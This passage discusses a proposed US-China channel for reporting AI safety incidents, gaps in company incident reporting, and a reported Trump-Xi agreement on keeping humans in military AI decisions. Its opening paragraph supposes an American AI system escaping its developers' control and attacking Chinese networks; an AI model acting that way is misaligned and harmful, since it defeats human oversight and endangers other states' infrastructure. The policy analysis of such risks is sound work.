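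Such a channel could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for sabotage. If an American AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might not believe this, but it would have another explanation to consider. Washington would first have to know what had happened, however, and Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and in China several agencies share oversight.

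The channel as described covers incidents involving a state's own models, so it would not cover a missile attack on another state's data centre. Officials could still use it to pass messages after a strike, as they could use embassies and existing telephone lines. Regular use in peacetime might help them recognise a genuine warning. But an attacker that wanted surprise would have to keep using the channel normally until the launch, and its victim might afterwards distrust any message sent through it.

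When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The agreement could reduce the risk that an automated warning system misreads a strike, but it would not keep a president from ordering one.
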